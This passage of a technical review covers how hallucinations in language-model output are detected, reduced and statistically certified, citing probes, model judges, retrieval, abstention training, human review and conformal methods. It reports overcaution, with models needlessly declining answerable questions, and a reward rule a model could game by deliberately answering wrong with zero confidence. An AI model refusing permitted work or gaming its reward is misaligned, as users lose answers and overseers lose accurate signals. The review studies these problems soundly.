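where h is the list of activations at one layer of the model. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ converts the result to a probability. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.87. A version that also trained small additions to the model reached 0.90, while semantic entropy adapted to long text scored 0.71.

The training and test labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, which searched the web to check each item. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, this labelling system found 80.6% of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged items as errors. The AUROC figures therefore measure agreement with an imperfect labeller.

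Obeso and colleagues found that a probe reading one model's activations can detect hallucinations in text from another. Customers of a hosted service, who cannot read its model's activations, could therefore try running its answers through an open model with such a probe.

Probes can also fail on unfamiliar subjects. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, tested an established probe called SAPLMA on biomedical questions with four models. Its AUROC was 0.76–0.83 when its training included biomedical questions, but fell to 0.55–0.64, not much better than guessing, when they trained it only on general questions. Their own probe, which first removes the part of the answer's activations that points in the same direction as the question's, scored 0.72–0.78 without biomedical training. A hospital should therefore not rely on a supplier's results on general-knowledge questions.

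### Checks against a source and model judges

An entailment check compares an answer with a document. The system splits the answer into claims, and a model trained on logical relations between sentences estimates whether the document supports each one (Cherif, *HalluScan*, 2026). If a retailer's policy allows 30 days for returns, "You have 60 days" should fail the check even if the assistant gives that answer every time. The check can go wrong if the system retrieves the wrong passage or splits the answer badly. It also detects only faithfulness errors, so an answer that accurately repeats an outdated policy will pass.

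A model judge is more flexible because its instructions can describe any kind of error. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Sol with five "decision models", which choose from a fixed set of verdicts and give a probability for each. The test had 9,852 items covering five types of error.

GPT-6 Sol and a decision model called Perplexity Decider both had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on sound and hallucinated answers) of 82.7% at detecting conflicts with a source document. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the sound ones, while Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%. Judging all 2,675 answers cost about $11 with GPT-6 Sol and 9 cents with Perplexity Decider. GPT-6 Sol was clearly better at detecting answers that broke the user's instructions,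 with a balanced accuracy of 78.9% against 71.1%.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that LLM judges sometimes flag errors that aren't there or misdescribe the answer they are judging. It also warns that a judge from the same model family as the system under test may have the same weaknesses and so miss its errors.

### Errors that repeat

Checking whether samples agree can only reveal errors that vary between samples. Pawar and colleagues measured how often this check fails, using seven datasets and four models, including GPT-5.4. Of the questions that led to hallucinations, the share whose sampled answers all fell into one cluster ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on financial summaries. Standard semantic entropy is zero when all the answers fall into one cluster.

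The 99% figure probably overstates how often the models repeated exactly the same error. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by overall similarity, so two summaries with different numbers could be put in the same cluster. A measure that keeps small differences in similarity scored 0.75 on GPT-5.4's financial summaries, while standard semantic entropy scored 0.49, so some of the answers probably differed in ways that the clustering hid.

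Tan and colleagues tested detectors separately on errors that varied and on errors that stayed the same across all 15 samples. The table gives the range of AUROC over four models and two sets of questions.

| Detector | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model that answered | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probes on that model and a second one | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

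Semantic entropy detected repeated errors no better than guessing, and sometimes did worse. Adding a second model helped because different models often repeat different errors. Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer to some questions, and Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. This supports using a detector based on a different model family, although both models date from 2024.

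The share of repeated errors also depends on the model. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) asked four small models each question three times. One model answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto, a footballer, plays. At least two of the three answers agreed in 16–30% of one model's hallucinations and in 59–77% of the other three models'.

Agreement scores separated these repeated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.34–0.55, compared with 0.80–0.96 for varying errors. That comparison is partly circular because the researchers used agreement both to sort the errors and to detect them. With measures of how much the full responses differed, the gap narrowed to 0.08–0.29 but remained for every model and dataset.

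Long answers can contain errors that follow from earlier ones. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared the first false claim in a run of false claims with those that came straight after it. In four Qwen3 models, the later claims were nearly four times as common (10,900 against 2,858), and their average semantic entropy was 28–34% lower. Chakrabarti attributes this to the model's confidence recovering as it continues from a false statement already in the text. The test compared false claims only with each other, so it shows that semantic entropy is a weaker warning sign for the later claims, but not how many errors a given cut-off would miss.

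Sampling at a higher temperature does not reliably improve hallucination detection. Pawar and colleagues trained classifiers that combine semantic entropy with token probabilities. The classifiers worked best at a temperature of 1.2 on questions that required several facts. On ambiguous questions, they worked best at 0.5, and at 1.2 they did no better than guessing.

A system with repeatable output can still use sampling to detect hallucinations, because the customer's answer and the samples for the check can come from separate runs. Farquhar and colleagues generated the answer at a temperature of 0.1 and the ten samples at a temperature of 1. An operator could likewise give the customer a deterministic answer and generate ten more for the check, using different recorded seeds. This would add roughly the computation of ten answers to each question.

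### Comparing detectors across tasks

Many papers test their own detector on a few datasets with their own settings. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions. The tasks included answering questions, summarising, solving maths problems, writing code and using tools. The main tests used four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini judged which answers were hallucinations.

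No family of detectors was best in every case, and detectors with more access to the model did not always do better. On Llama-3.2-3B, the average AUROC was 0.661 for detectors that used only text, 0.665 for those that also used probabilities, and 0.659 for those that read activations. Scores differed much more within a family. Among the detectors that read activations, MIND scored 0.75 and CCS scored 0.57. Asking the model to state its confidence also worked poorly, with a score of 0.58.

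Scores depended as much on the task as on the method. On the same model, the SAPLMA probe scored 0.86 for tool use and 0.57 for summaries. Semantic entropy averaged 0.59–0.66 on question answering across the four models, well below the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported. Li and colleagues used different models and questions, and five samples instead of ten, so the two results do not contradict each other.

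They do illustrate the main argument of Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, that a score depends on the benchmark as well as the detector. In one of the paper's examples, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether the benchmark marks errors by character, word, name or sentence.

Cherif tested six detection methods on answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Three of the methods, including semantic entropy and a model judge, tended to score correct answers as more suspicious than incorrect ones. An operator who installed one of these without testing it on their own model could withhold good answers and release bad ones.

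### False alarms when most claims are true

Even a fairly accurate detector raises many false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false, and a detector flags 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. It flags 40 false claims and 95 true ones, so most of its 135 flags are false alarms, and it misses 10 false claims.

The next table compares this detector with the two judges that Liu and colleagues tested, assuming that the judges' rates for source conflicts would apply to the same 1,000 claims.

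| Detector | False claims caught | False claims missed | True claims flagged | Error rate among unflagged claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 0 | 5.0% |
| The detector in the example | 40 | 10 | 95 | 1.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47 | 3 | 274 | 0.4% |
| Perplexity Decider | 34 | 16 | 30 | 1.7% |

The two judges have the same balanced accuracy but would suit different customers. A hospital might accept 274 unnecessary checks to reduce missed errors to three. A shop with no staff to review flagged answers might prefer Perplexity Decider.

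Benchmarks can understate the share of a detector's flags that are false alarms, because they often contain a much higher proportion of errors than real use does. About 35% of the answers in Liu and colleagues' source-conflict test were hallucinated. At that rate, 81% of the example detector's flags would be correct, compared with 30% when only 5% of claims are false.

Some detectors do much better. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors on real scientific peer reviews, where hallucinations were rare. Claude Opus 4.7 found 85% of them with a false-positive rate of 0.3%. A specially trained Qwen model found all of them, but with a false-positive rate of 22.1%. The paper suggests using such a detector for a first screening and leaving the final decision to a person or a stronger model. That second check can remove false alarms, but it cannot recover hallucinations that the screening missed. The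 test included only 20 hallucinations, so the Qwen model's true detection rate could be as low as about 83%.

### Detector tests in a quality claim

A detector test can support a promise about the detector. The retailer's supplier might offer this one:

> On 1,000 answers about deadlines drawn at random from the Retailer's conversations, Detector 1.4 shall flag at least 80% of the wrong deadlines and no more than 10% of the right ones.

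Assessors would have to check all 1,000 answers, because checking only the flagged ones would not reveal the errors the detector missed. Even then, the result would be imprecise. If 50 deadlines were wrong and the detector flagged 40 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 67% to 89%. A more accurate assistant makes fewer errors, so the test would need a larger sample. Assessors could plant errors instead, but the detector may catch planted errors more or less often than real ones.

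This promise does not guarantee customers a particular error rate, because that also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. With 50 wrong answers in 1,000, withholding every flagged answer would leave an error rate of 1.2%. If an update doubled the number of wrong answers to 100, the error rate with the same detector would be 2.4%. A supplier that wants to promise a limit on errors must measure the assistant and detector together. Withheld answers also count towards any limit on abstention. In the first case, the system would withhold 13.5% of its answers, most of them correct. Statistical methods such as conformal prediction can help set a cut-off with a provable average error rate.

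None of these detectors supports a guarantee for every output, because each can miss a false answer. The supplier should rerun the test whenever the model changes, since a new model may repeat more of its errors even if it makes fewer.

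## Tests of methods for reducing hallucinations

Detectors flag false answers after a model produces them. Suppliers can also try to prevent false answers by giving the model documents, training it to decline or restricting what it can write. They can then check or correct its answers before anyone relies on them. These methods can work well, but they usually leave more questions unanswered, take longer or cost more.

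### Retrieval

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the model relevant documents along with the question. A typical system works as follows:

1. Software cuts the operator's documents into passages and indexes them.
2. When a question arrives, a search program finds the passages that best match it, by shared words, similar meaning or both.
3. The system adds the best few passages to the prompt.
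4. The model writes an answer, often with citations.

The search may return the wrong passage, such as last year's returns policy. The model may misread the right passage and apply the deadline for shoes to electronics. It may also cite a real passage that does not support its claim, as often happened when models used web search in HalluHard.

When the documents contain the answer, RAG can prevent most errors. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested RAG products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai, and GPT-5.4 without documents, on 1,000 short factual questions. Wrong answers fell from more than 55% without documents to 2–3% with them. CustomGPT.ai ran the test, although its product did not come first. The conditions favoured retrieval, because the library held one document for each question and 982 of the 1,000 documents contained the answer.

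For the other 18 questions, the right response was to decline. Over three rounds (54 attempts each), Google's product answered 53 times, OpenAI's 12 times and CustomGPT.ai's 9 times. Of the 53 answers from Google's product, 33 were right, evidently because the model had learned the information in training. Such knowledge would not help a company whose private documents were never in the training data.

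*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this problem on a larger scale. It gave 27 models a March 2025 copy of a wiki about the video game Minecraft, then asked 700 questions answerable from the wiki and 300 about later additions to the game. The table shows averages over 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

| | No retrieval | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
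| Admitted lacking the answer, when the wiki did not have it | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy, when the wiki had the answer | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

Extra searches barely improved accuracy and made models less likely to abstain when they lacked the answer. After one search, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined a question about a new creature called the Sulfur Cube. After more searching, it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. Other models answered that new items did not exist. A retailer's assistant might make the same error about a newly launched product. The prompt did not warn models that the game might contain newer items, and such a warning might have helped.

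The search found the intended passage for 91% of the answerable questions, but accuracy after one search was 68.5%. Missing passages can therefore explain at most 9 of the 31.5 points lost. Most of the shortfall arose after the search, when models misused the passages or declined to answer unnecessarily.

The type of search also affects how often models hallucinate. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) compared a standard search that matches both words and meaning with one that uses explicit logical conditions on words, after removing the passages needed to answer each question. The logical search raised refusals from 76.7% to 82.8% and cut hallucinations from 12.8% to 8.3%, probably because finding nothing in an exact search is a clearer sign that the answer is missing than a list of loosely related passages.

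Models can also be too cautious. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, declined to answer 25.9% of the questions for which it had sufficient information.

### Training a model to decline

In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers to each training question, a rule scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can choose a rule that scores "I don't know" above a wrong answer.

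In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by giving each answer one point if a second model found no conflict between it and documents from the web, and zero otherwise. Abstentions also earned the point, because they conflicted with nothing. They tested the model without documents on short factual questions (PopQA) and multiple-choice science questions (GPQA). Some figures below are calculated from their published rates.

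| Test | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| PopQA, after training | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| GPQA, before training | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| GPQA, after training | 44% | 28% | 28% |

On PopQA, the training removed 44 wrong answers per 100 questions and only about two right ones. The model's accuracy when forced to guess stayed about the same, so the training had erased little or no knowledge. But 60% of the answers it still gave were wrong, so it remained unreliable despite the large reduction.

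The scoring rule can make answers less helpful. When Chen and colleagues instead rewarded the share of claims that documents supported, errors also fell, but a score for general helpfulness dropped from 54.7 to 42.2. With the one-or-zero rule, it was 53.9. The model trained on the share of supported claims had learned to write true statements that were vague or irrelevant.

A reward for abstaining may work for one model but not for another. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained two small models on medical multiple-choice questions and gave 0.3 points for "I don't know". Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, and it declined 41% of questions. Granite-3.3-2B declined every question. The same training failed on open-ended questions because the models rarely answered "I don't know", so there were almost no such answers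 to reward.

*KARL* (2026) describes how a model can get stuck in an "abstention trap". A common scoring rule gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, many questions produce only wrong answers and abstentions, so the model learns to abstain. Once it abstains on every attempt at a question, all the scores are equal. The algorithm learns from differences between scores, so it stops learning from that question. *TIAR* (2026) proposes making the reward for abstaining depend on how often the model's attempts to answer a question succeed. The reward ranges from −1 if they all succeed to 1 if they all fail.

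Developers can also train the model to answer and state its confidence. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) makes a mathematical case for this approach, which is close to a method that Damani and colleagues used in 2025. A rule of this kind is

reward = a × y − b × (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the stated confidence, and a and b are weights. On average, the penalty is smallest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. The weight a must exceed b. Otherwise, a model could do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, an honest attempt with a 20% chance of success earns −0.06 on average, while the deliberate error earns 0.

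If the stated confidence is well calibrated, each customer can choose a cut-off without retraining the model.

### Coverage and error

Thakur and colleagues also tested three models that developers had trained to abstain. Trust-Align 3B had a correct abstention rate of 89.3%, compared with 35.7% for its base model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. The training had reduced errors mostly by lowering the share of questions answered.

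Suppose a retailer can choose between two assistants. Whenever an assistant declines a question, a staff member answers it correctly at a cost of $5.

| Per 100 questions | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 95 | 70 |
| Right | 85 | 68 |
| Wrong | 10 | 2 |
| Declined | 5 | 30 |
| Wrong, out of answers given | 10.5% | 2.9% |
| Total cost if each error costs $10 | $125 | $170 |
| Total cost if each error costs $50 | $525 | $250 |

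System B avoids eight errors by sending 25 more questions to staff, or about three per error. It is the better choice if an error costs more than about $15.60. A shop that only has to apologise for a wrong deadline might prefer A, while a hospital would almost certainly prefer B if staff could take the extra questions. If no staff are available, declining to answer could be more harmful than the table suggests.

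Without a minimum coverage, System A could meet a limit of two wrong answers per 100 questions by answering only 19 of the 100, chosen at random. It would then give about 17 right answers, while System B would meet the same limit with 68 right answers. A limit on the share of *answers* that are wrong would prevent this, but a supplier could still meet it by answering only the easiest questions. The retailer should therefore set a minimum coverage, and perhaps a separate one for each type of question.

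A model can make fewer errors without giving fewer right answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%. Llama declined to answer where Gemma guessed wrongly. Buyers can look for such differences by comparing systems at the same coverage.

### Constrained output and revision

With constrained output, software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest to total 100%. Suppose a model gives "30 days" a probability of 50%, "60 days" 30% and "45 days" 20%. If 30 is correct and the shop never uses 45, forbidding "45 days" raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 62.5%. The remaining 37.5% goes to "60 days", which is valid in form but false.

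The permitted answers should include "not found", because models may otherwise invent something, as they did in Niimi's test. Cherif describes less strict methods that raise the probability of tokens agreeing with a source, but these can make the text less fluent or varied.

A model can also review and revise its own draft. This can catch obvious mistakes, but Cherif points out that if the model lacked the knowledge to answer correctly, it is unlikely to find the error this way.

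Sometimes a simple instruction achieves most of the reduction in hallucinations. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested older GPT models on 50 items, first with an instruction to abstain when evidence was missing and then with an added mechanism to block unsupported answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had no hallucinations with the instruction alone, so the mechanism could not reduce their rates further. With the mechanism added, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 6% to 4%, or from three items to two. The two GPT-4o models needlessly declined 10% of answerable items.

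A system has more information for revising a draft when it can check the draft against a source. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared deleting unsupported claims with replacing or rewriting them. The version that could rewrite claims reduced the share of answers judged hallucinatory by 28.4 percentage points with a Qwen model as the judge, 20.9 with Llama and 1.5 with Gemma. A supplier could choose the judge that gives the best result, so a contract should specify who or what decides whether an answer is hallucinatory.

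Deletion left fewer hallucinations than rewriting but also removed supported information. One claim combined an unsupported date with a correct prison sentence, and deletion removed both. Replacement could change the point of an answer. In one case, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sourced sentence about its menu.

### Citation lookup and rules

Citation lookup checks a model's references against a conventional database. Software extracts each citation, searches for it, compares details such as the court and year, and flags any mismatch. It should catch *Hartwell*, which does not exist, and a real case cited with the wrong year. It can also wrongly flag a genuine ruling that is missing from the database.

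Checking that a cited source exists does not show that it supports the claim. On HalluHard's research questions, once models could search the web, unsupported claims were more common than nonexistent sources, so even perfect lookup would have left most of the errors in place.

The system can instead find its evidence before it writes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool the researchers built for courts. It selects quotations from the case file, verifies them and then writes its explanation from them. Work from 2024 had found that this order produced fewer unsupported claims than writing the text and citations together. The quotations are then genuine, but the tool can still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

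Rules can check anything that a conventional program can compute, such as whether a deadline appears in the policy or an invoice adds up. Strict rules may reject a lot of output. In *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation* (2026), a rule-based check rejected about a third of the artificial cancer records. A record that passes may still contain errors that no rule covers.

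### Human review

Human reviewers can judge things that no rule covers, but they often miss errors in fluent text. In 2025 the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gave doctors in Pakistan fictitious cases and optional advice from GPT-4o. The researchers planted serious errors in one group's advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

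Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

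People also struggle to check agents' work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors in an agent's record of its steps. A new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults.

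Review can work well if the evidence is easy to check. Worledge and colleagues asked 66 law students to check debt-collection cases against seven legal requirements, with or without a tool the researchers had built to highlight the relevant passages in the court filings. Students with the tool were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. In an audit of 188 cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled against a defendant by default, 4% had defects that unaided review had missed and that should have prevented the ruling.

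*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how users respond to AI errors. Citations tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers because they made checking easier. Explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, and general warnings that AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects.

More specific warnings may do better. The trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 doctors advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was seriously wrong in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on the judgments of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it does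 not show which one helped.

Systems with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Review can also take time without improving anything. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that staff at a New York health system used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages.

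Reviewers who expect few errors may stop looking for them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI model as the reviewer. When the prompt gave an error rate of 3% but the true rate was 30%, the model looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained wrong figures. When the prompt gave the true rate, the model looked something up in every review, and no finished brief contained wrong figures. People may behave differently, but a supplier that advertises a low error rate could plausibly weaken the review that its customers depend on.

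A promise that a person will review every answer guarantees a process but sets no limit on the error rate. To support an error-rate guarantee, the supplier would have to measure the errors that remain after review, with reviewers given the same time and information they will have in practice.

### Lower averages and remaining errors

Experiments on reducing hallucinations usually compare average error rates on a chosen task. A lower average can hide a higher error rate on some questions. Suppose a retailer's assistant gives wrong answers to 10% of 900 questions about established products and 10% of 100 questions about new ones. After the retailer adds retrieval, the error rate falls to 3% for established products but doubles to 20% for new ones. The overall rate still falls, from 10% to 4.7%.

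The average can also hide how serious the remaining errors are. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a pilot study of 356 AI-drafted medical notes. Edits affected only 9% of the text in the median case, but 5.3% of the notes contained an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if nobody had corrected it.

A method that helps one model can make another worse. In the test with artificial cancer records, retrieval raised the share of records that passed the quality rules from 87.5% to 100% for Llama-3.3-70B, but lowered it from 22.9% to 13.8% for ClinicalCamel, whose output often broke down completely. These experiments give a supplier good reasons to try a method, but they don't establish an upper limit on errors with another model or set of questions.

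## Statistical certificates and machine-checked outputs

Statistical certificates and machine checks can also limit the errors that remain. A statistical certificate uses a sample of checked answers to bound how often a system will be wrong on similar questions. A machine check establishes a precise property of a single output, such as the validity of a proof. Together they provide the strongest argument that suppliers can guarantee the quality of LLM output, although each guarantee is narrower than it may appear.

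### Setting a cut-off from checked examples

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a provable average error rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, used it to remove doubtful claims from long answers. Their method, conformal factuality, works as follows:

1. An operator collects questions like those the system will receive and has the model answer them. These answers form the calibration set.
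2. A language model splits each answer into separate claims.
3. A scoring method, which can be any hallucination detector, rates how likely each claim is to be true. In the version that worked best, GPT-4 generated five more answers to the question and counted how many of them contained the claim.
4. People check each claim and label it true or false.
5. For each answer, software finds the lowest cut-off that would delete every false claim. This is the answer's safe cut-off.
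6. The software sorts the safe cut-offs and chooses one that is high enough for the target share of answers.
7. In use, the system splits and scores each new answer in the same way, deletes the claims below the chosen cut-off and merges the rest into a shorter answer.

Suppose a retailer's assistant gives an answer with four claims during calibration:

| Claim | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| You can return shoes within 30 days | 0.95 | True |
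| You need the receipt | 0.80 | True |
| Return postage is free | 0.62 | False |
| Refunds take five days | 0.40 | True |

With scores rounded to two decimal places, the safe cut-off is 0.63. It deletes the false claim about postage but also the true claim about refunds.

If n is the number of calibration answers and α is the acceptable error rate, the operator uses the safe cut-off in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

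counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 answers and an error rate of 10%, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the operator uses the 90th smallest.

A new answer also has a safe cut-off, but it is unknown. If the new answer comes from the same source as the other 99, its safe cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, it is no higher than the chosen cut-off, so the system deletes every false claim. The probability that the system deletes them all is therefore at least 90%.

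The guarantee would hold even if the scores were random, but the cut-off would then have to be so high that few claims remained. The calibration set needs at least 9 answers for an error rate of 10%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. Filtering the answers raised the share with no false claims from about 30% to 80% for short biographies, from 78% to 93% for questions people typed into Google, and from 75% to 95% for maths problems. For the biographies, reaching 80% required deleting about half the claims. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter kept his career at *The Globe and Mail* but removed his date and place of birth.

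### What the certificate promises

For the example with 99 answers, the promise is this:

If the calibration answers and the new answer come from the same source, the probability that the filtered answer contains a false claim is at most 10%.

The 90% probability is an average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn and the questions a customer might ask. The chance that a particular answer is free of false claims may be much lower if the question is hard.

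Each operator has only one calibration set, which may be unrepresentative. A system calibrated on 99 answers would usually have a long-run error rate between about 5% and 17%, even though the average over many such systems would be 10% or less. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 answers into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, the results had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, partly because the test sets were small.

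A buyer would prefer a limit that holds for the system it actually buys. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies a method that comes closer to this by withholding whole outputs that score below a cut-off. In its simplest form, a cut-off passes if

observed error rate + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m) ≤ target

where m is the number of calibration outputs above the cut-off and δ is the accepted risk that the certificate is wrong. With 1,000 such outputs and a 10% risk, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. To certify an error rate of 10%, the operator must therefore observe no more than 6.1%.

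These certificates limit false statements but not omissions, which can be just as misleading. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, reverse the method to make sure a summary keeps the important sentences of a document. People mark those sentences in 100 documents, and for each document, software finds the highest cut-off that would keep all of them. For an error rate of 10%, the operator uses the 10th smallest of these cut-offs. The summary consists of sentences copied from the source, and the guarantee no longer applies if an LLM rewrites them to read more smoothly.

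Conformal factuality has a similar weak point in its last step, where an LLM merges the surviving claims into prose. Mohri and Hashimoto assume that this merging neither adds nor removes claims.

### Changed questions and models

The proof does not cover new cases that differ from the calibration cases. Kotte calibrated cut-offs on one dataset and tested them on another. In the 16 transfers where the model's error rate was above the target, the system missed its target 14 times. Continually adjusting the cut-off fixed none of these failures, although it helped when the questions changed gradually.

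Kotte also tested a monitor that received feedback on whether each answer was right. It certified none of the 16 transfers, and still released 65–97% of outputs where the target was achievable. A retailer could use such a monitor if staff checked the answers afterwards, but many operators never find out whether an answer was right.

Changing the model can have the same effect. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, filtered answers from a small Qwen model with a cut-off calibrated on claims from GPT-4. The share of answers free of false claims fell below the target, especially for maths problems and strict targets. Calibrating on the Qwen model's own answers largely fixed the problem.

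They also replaced some true claims in the answers with plausible false ones, and the system again missed its target. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set brought the system back to its target, but it also made the cut-off stricter, which left many more answers empty. An operator can therefore prepare for a known change, but only by guessing how common the new errors will be and accepting less useful answers.

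### Wrong labels and dependent claims

The certificate is reliable only if the labels are accurate. If the people checking the answers overlook a false claim in 3% of the filtered answers, a certified error rate of 10% could really be 13%. Marking true claims as false mainly causes unnecessary deletions. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves because they found extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd workers.

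Hiring experts to label hundreds of answers is expensive, so researchers often use a model instead. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o's labels with human judgments on 40 claims. The F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken labels, was 0.898 out of 1, and in most disagreements GPT-4o had marked a true claim as false. This level of agreement is encouraging, but 40 claims are too few to support a certificate for a 1% error rate.

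A different problem arises when claims depend on each other. A standard proof that the square root of 2 is irrational begins by supposing that it equals a fraction p/q. The proof then derives p² = 2q² and concludes from this that p² is even. If the system deletes the equation, the conclusion loses its support. The statistical guarantee still holds because it treats the whole answer as one case, even though the shortened proof is no longer a valid argument.

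Coherent factuality is a method that keeps a step only if it also keeps every earlier step on which it depends. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) report in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* that, with hand-made scoring rules, this method removes up to 60% of true claims at strict targets. They trained the scoring rule to keep as many true claims as possible. In the best cases, the trained rule kept 141% more true claims than the older rule on one set of maths problems and 61% more on a mixed set of reasoning, maths, science and general-knowledge questions.

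*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) takes the simpler approach of keeping only the steps of a solution that come before the first suspicious one. In one example, James has 30 fire, 20 grass and 40 water cards. He loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards, and the question asks what percentage of his cards are now water cards. The model correctly calculated that he started with 90 cards and had 32 water cards after the loss. It then gave the new total as 90 + 14 = 104, without subtracting the 8 lost cards. That step had a risk score of 0.473, above the cut-off of 0.156, so the system kept only the first two steps. A second model continued from there and got the right answer, 33%.

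With a target of at most a 5% risk of keeping an error, this method kept 81.6% of steps on a set of school maths problems. Accepting or rejecting whole solutions kept 77.9%, but the margins of error overlap. In tests on two datasets with four repair models, starting from the kept steps gave more correct final answers than the best alternative in five of the eight combinations. The certificate does not cover those final answers. Cheung and colleagues also warn that changing the task, prompts, model or labelling rules may require new calibration.

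### Groups with higher error rates

A certified average can also hide differences between groups. Rubashevskii and colleagues calibrated one cut-off on answers about eight categories of subject, aiming for 80% of answers to contain no false claims. They compared it with an adaptive method, in which a small neural network predicts from the question's wording how strict the cut-off should be. Ordinary conformal calibration on separate examples then corrects the predictions.

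| Category and model | One cut-off | Adaptive cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Inventions, Mistral 7B | 86% | 81% |
| Landmarks, Mistral 7B | 73% | 79% |
| Films, Gemma 3 12B | 88% | 80% |
| Artworks, Gemma 3 12B | 65% | 81% |

The adaptive method made the results much more even, but its guarantee covers only the overall average. Both methods also deleted more than 80% of the true claims.

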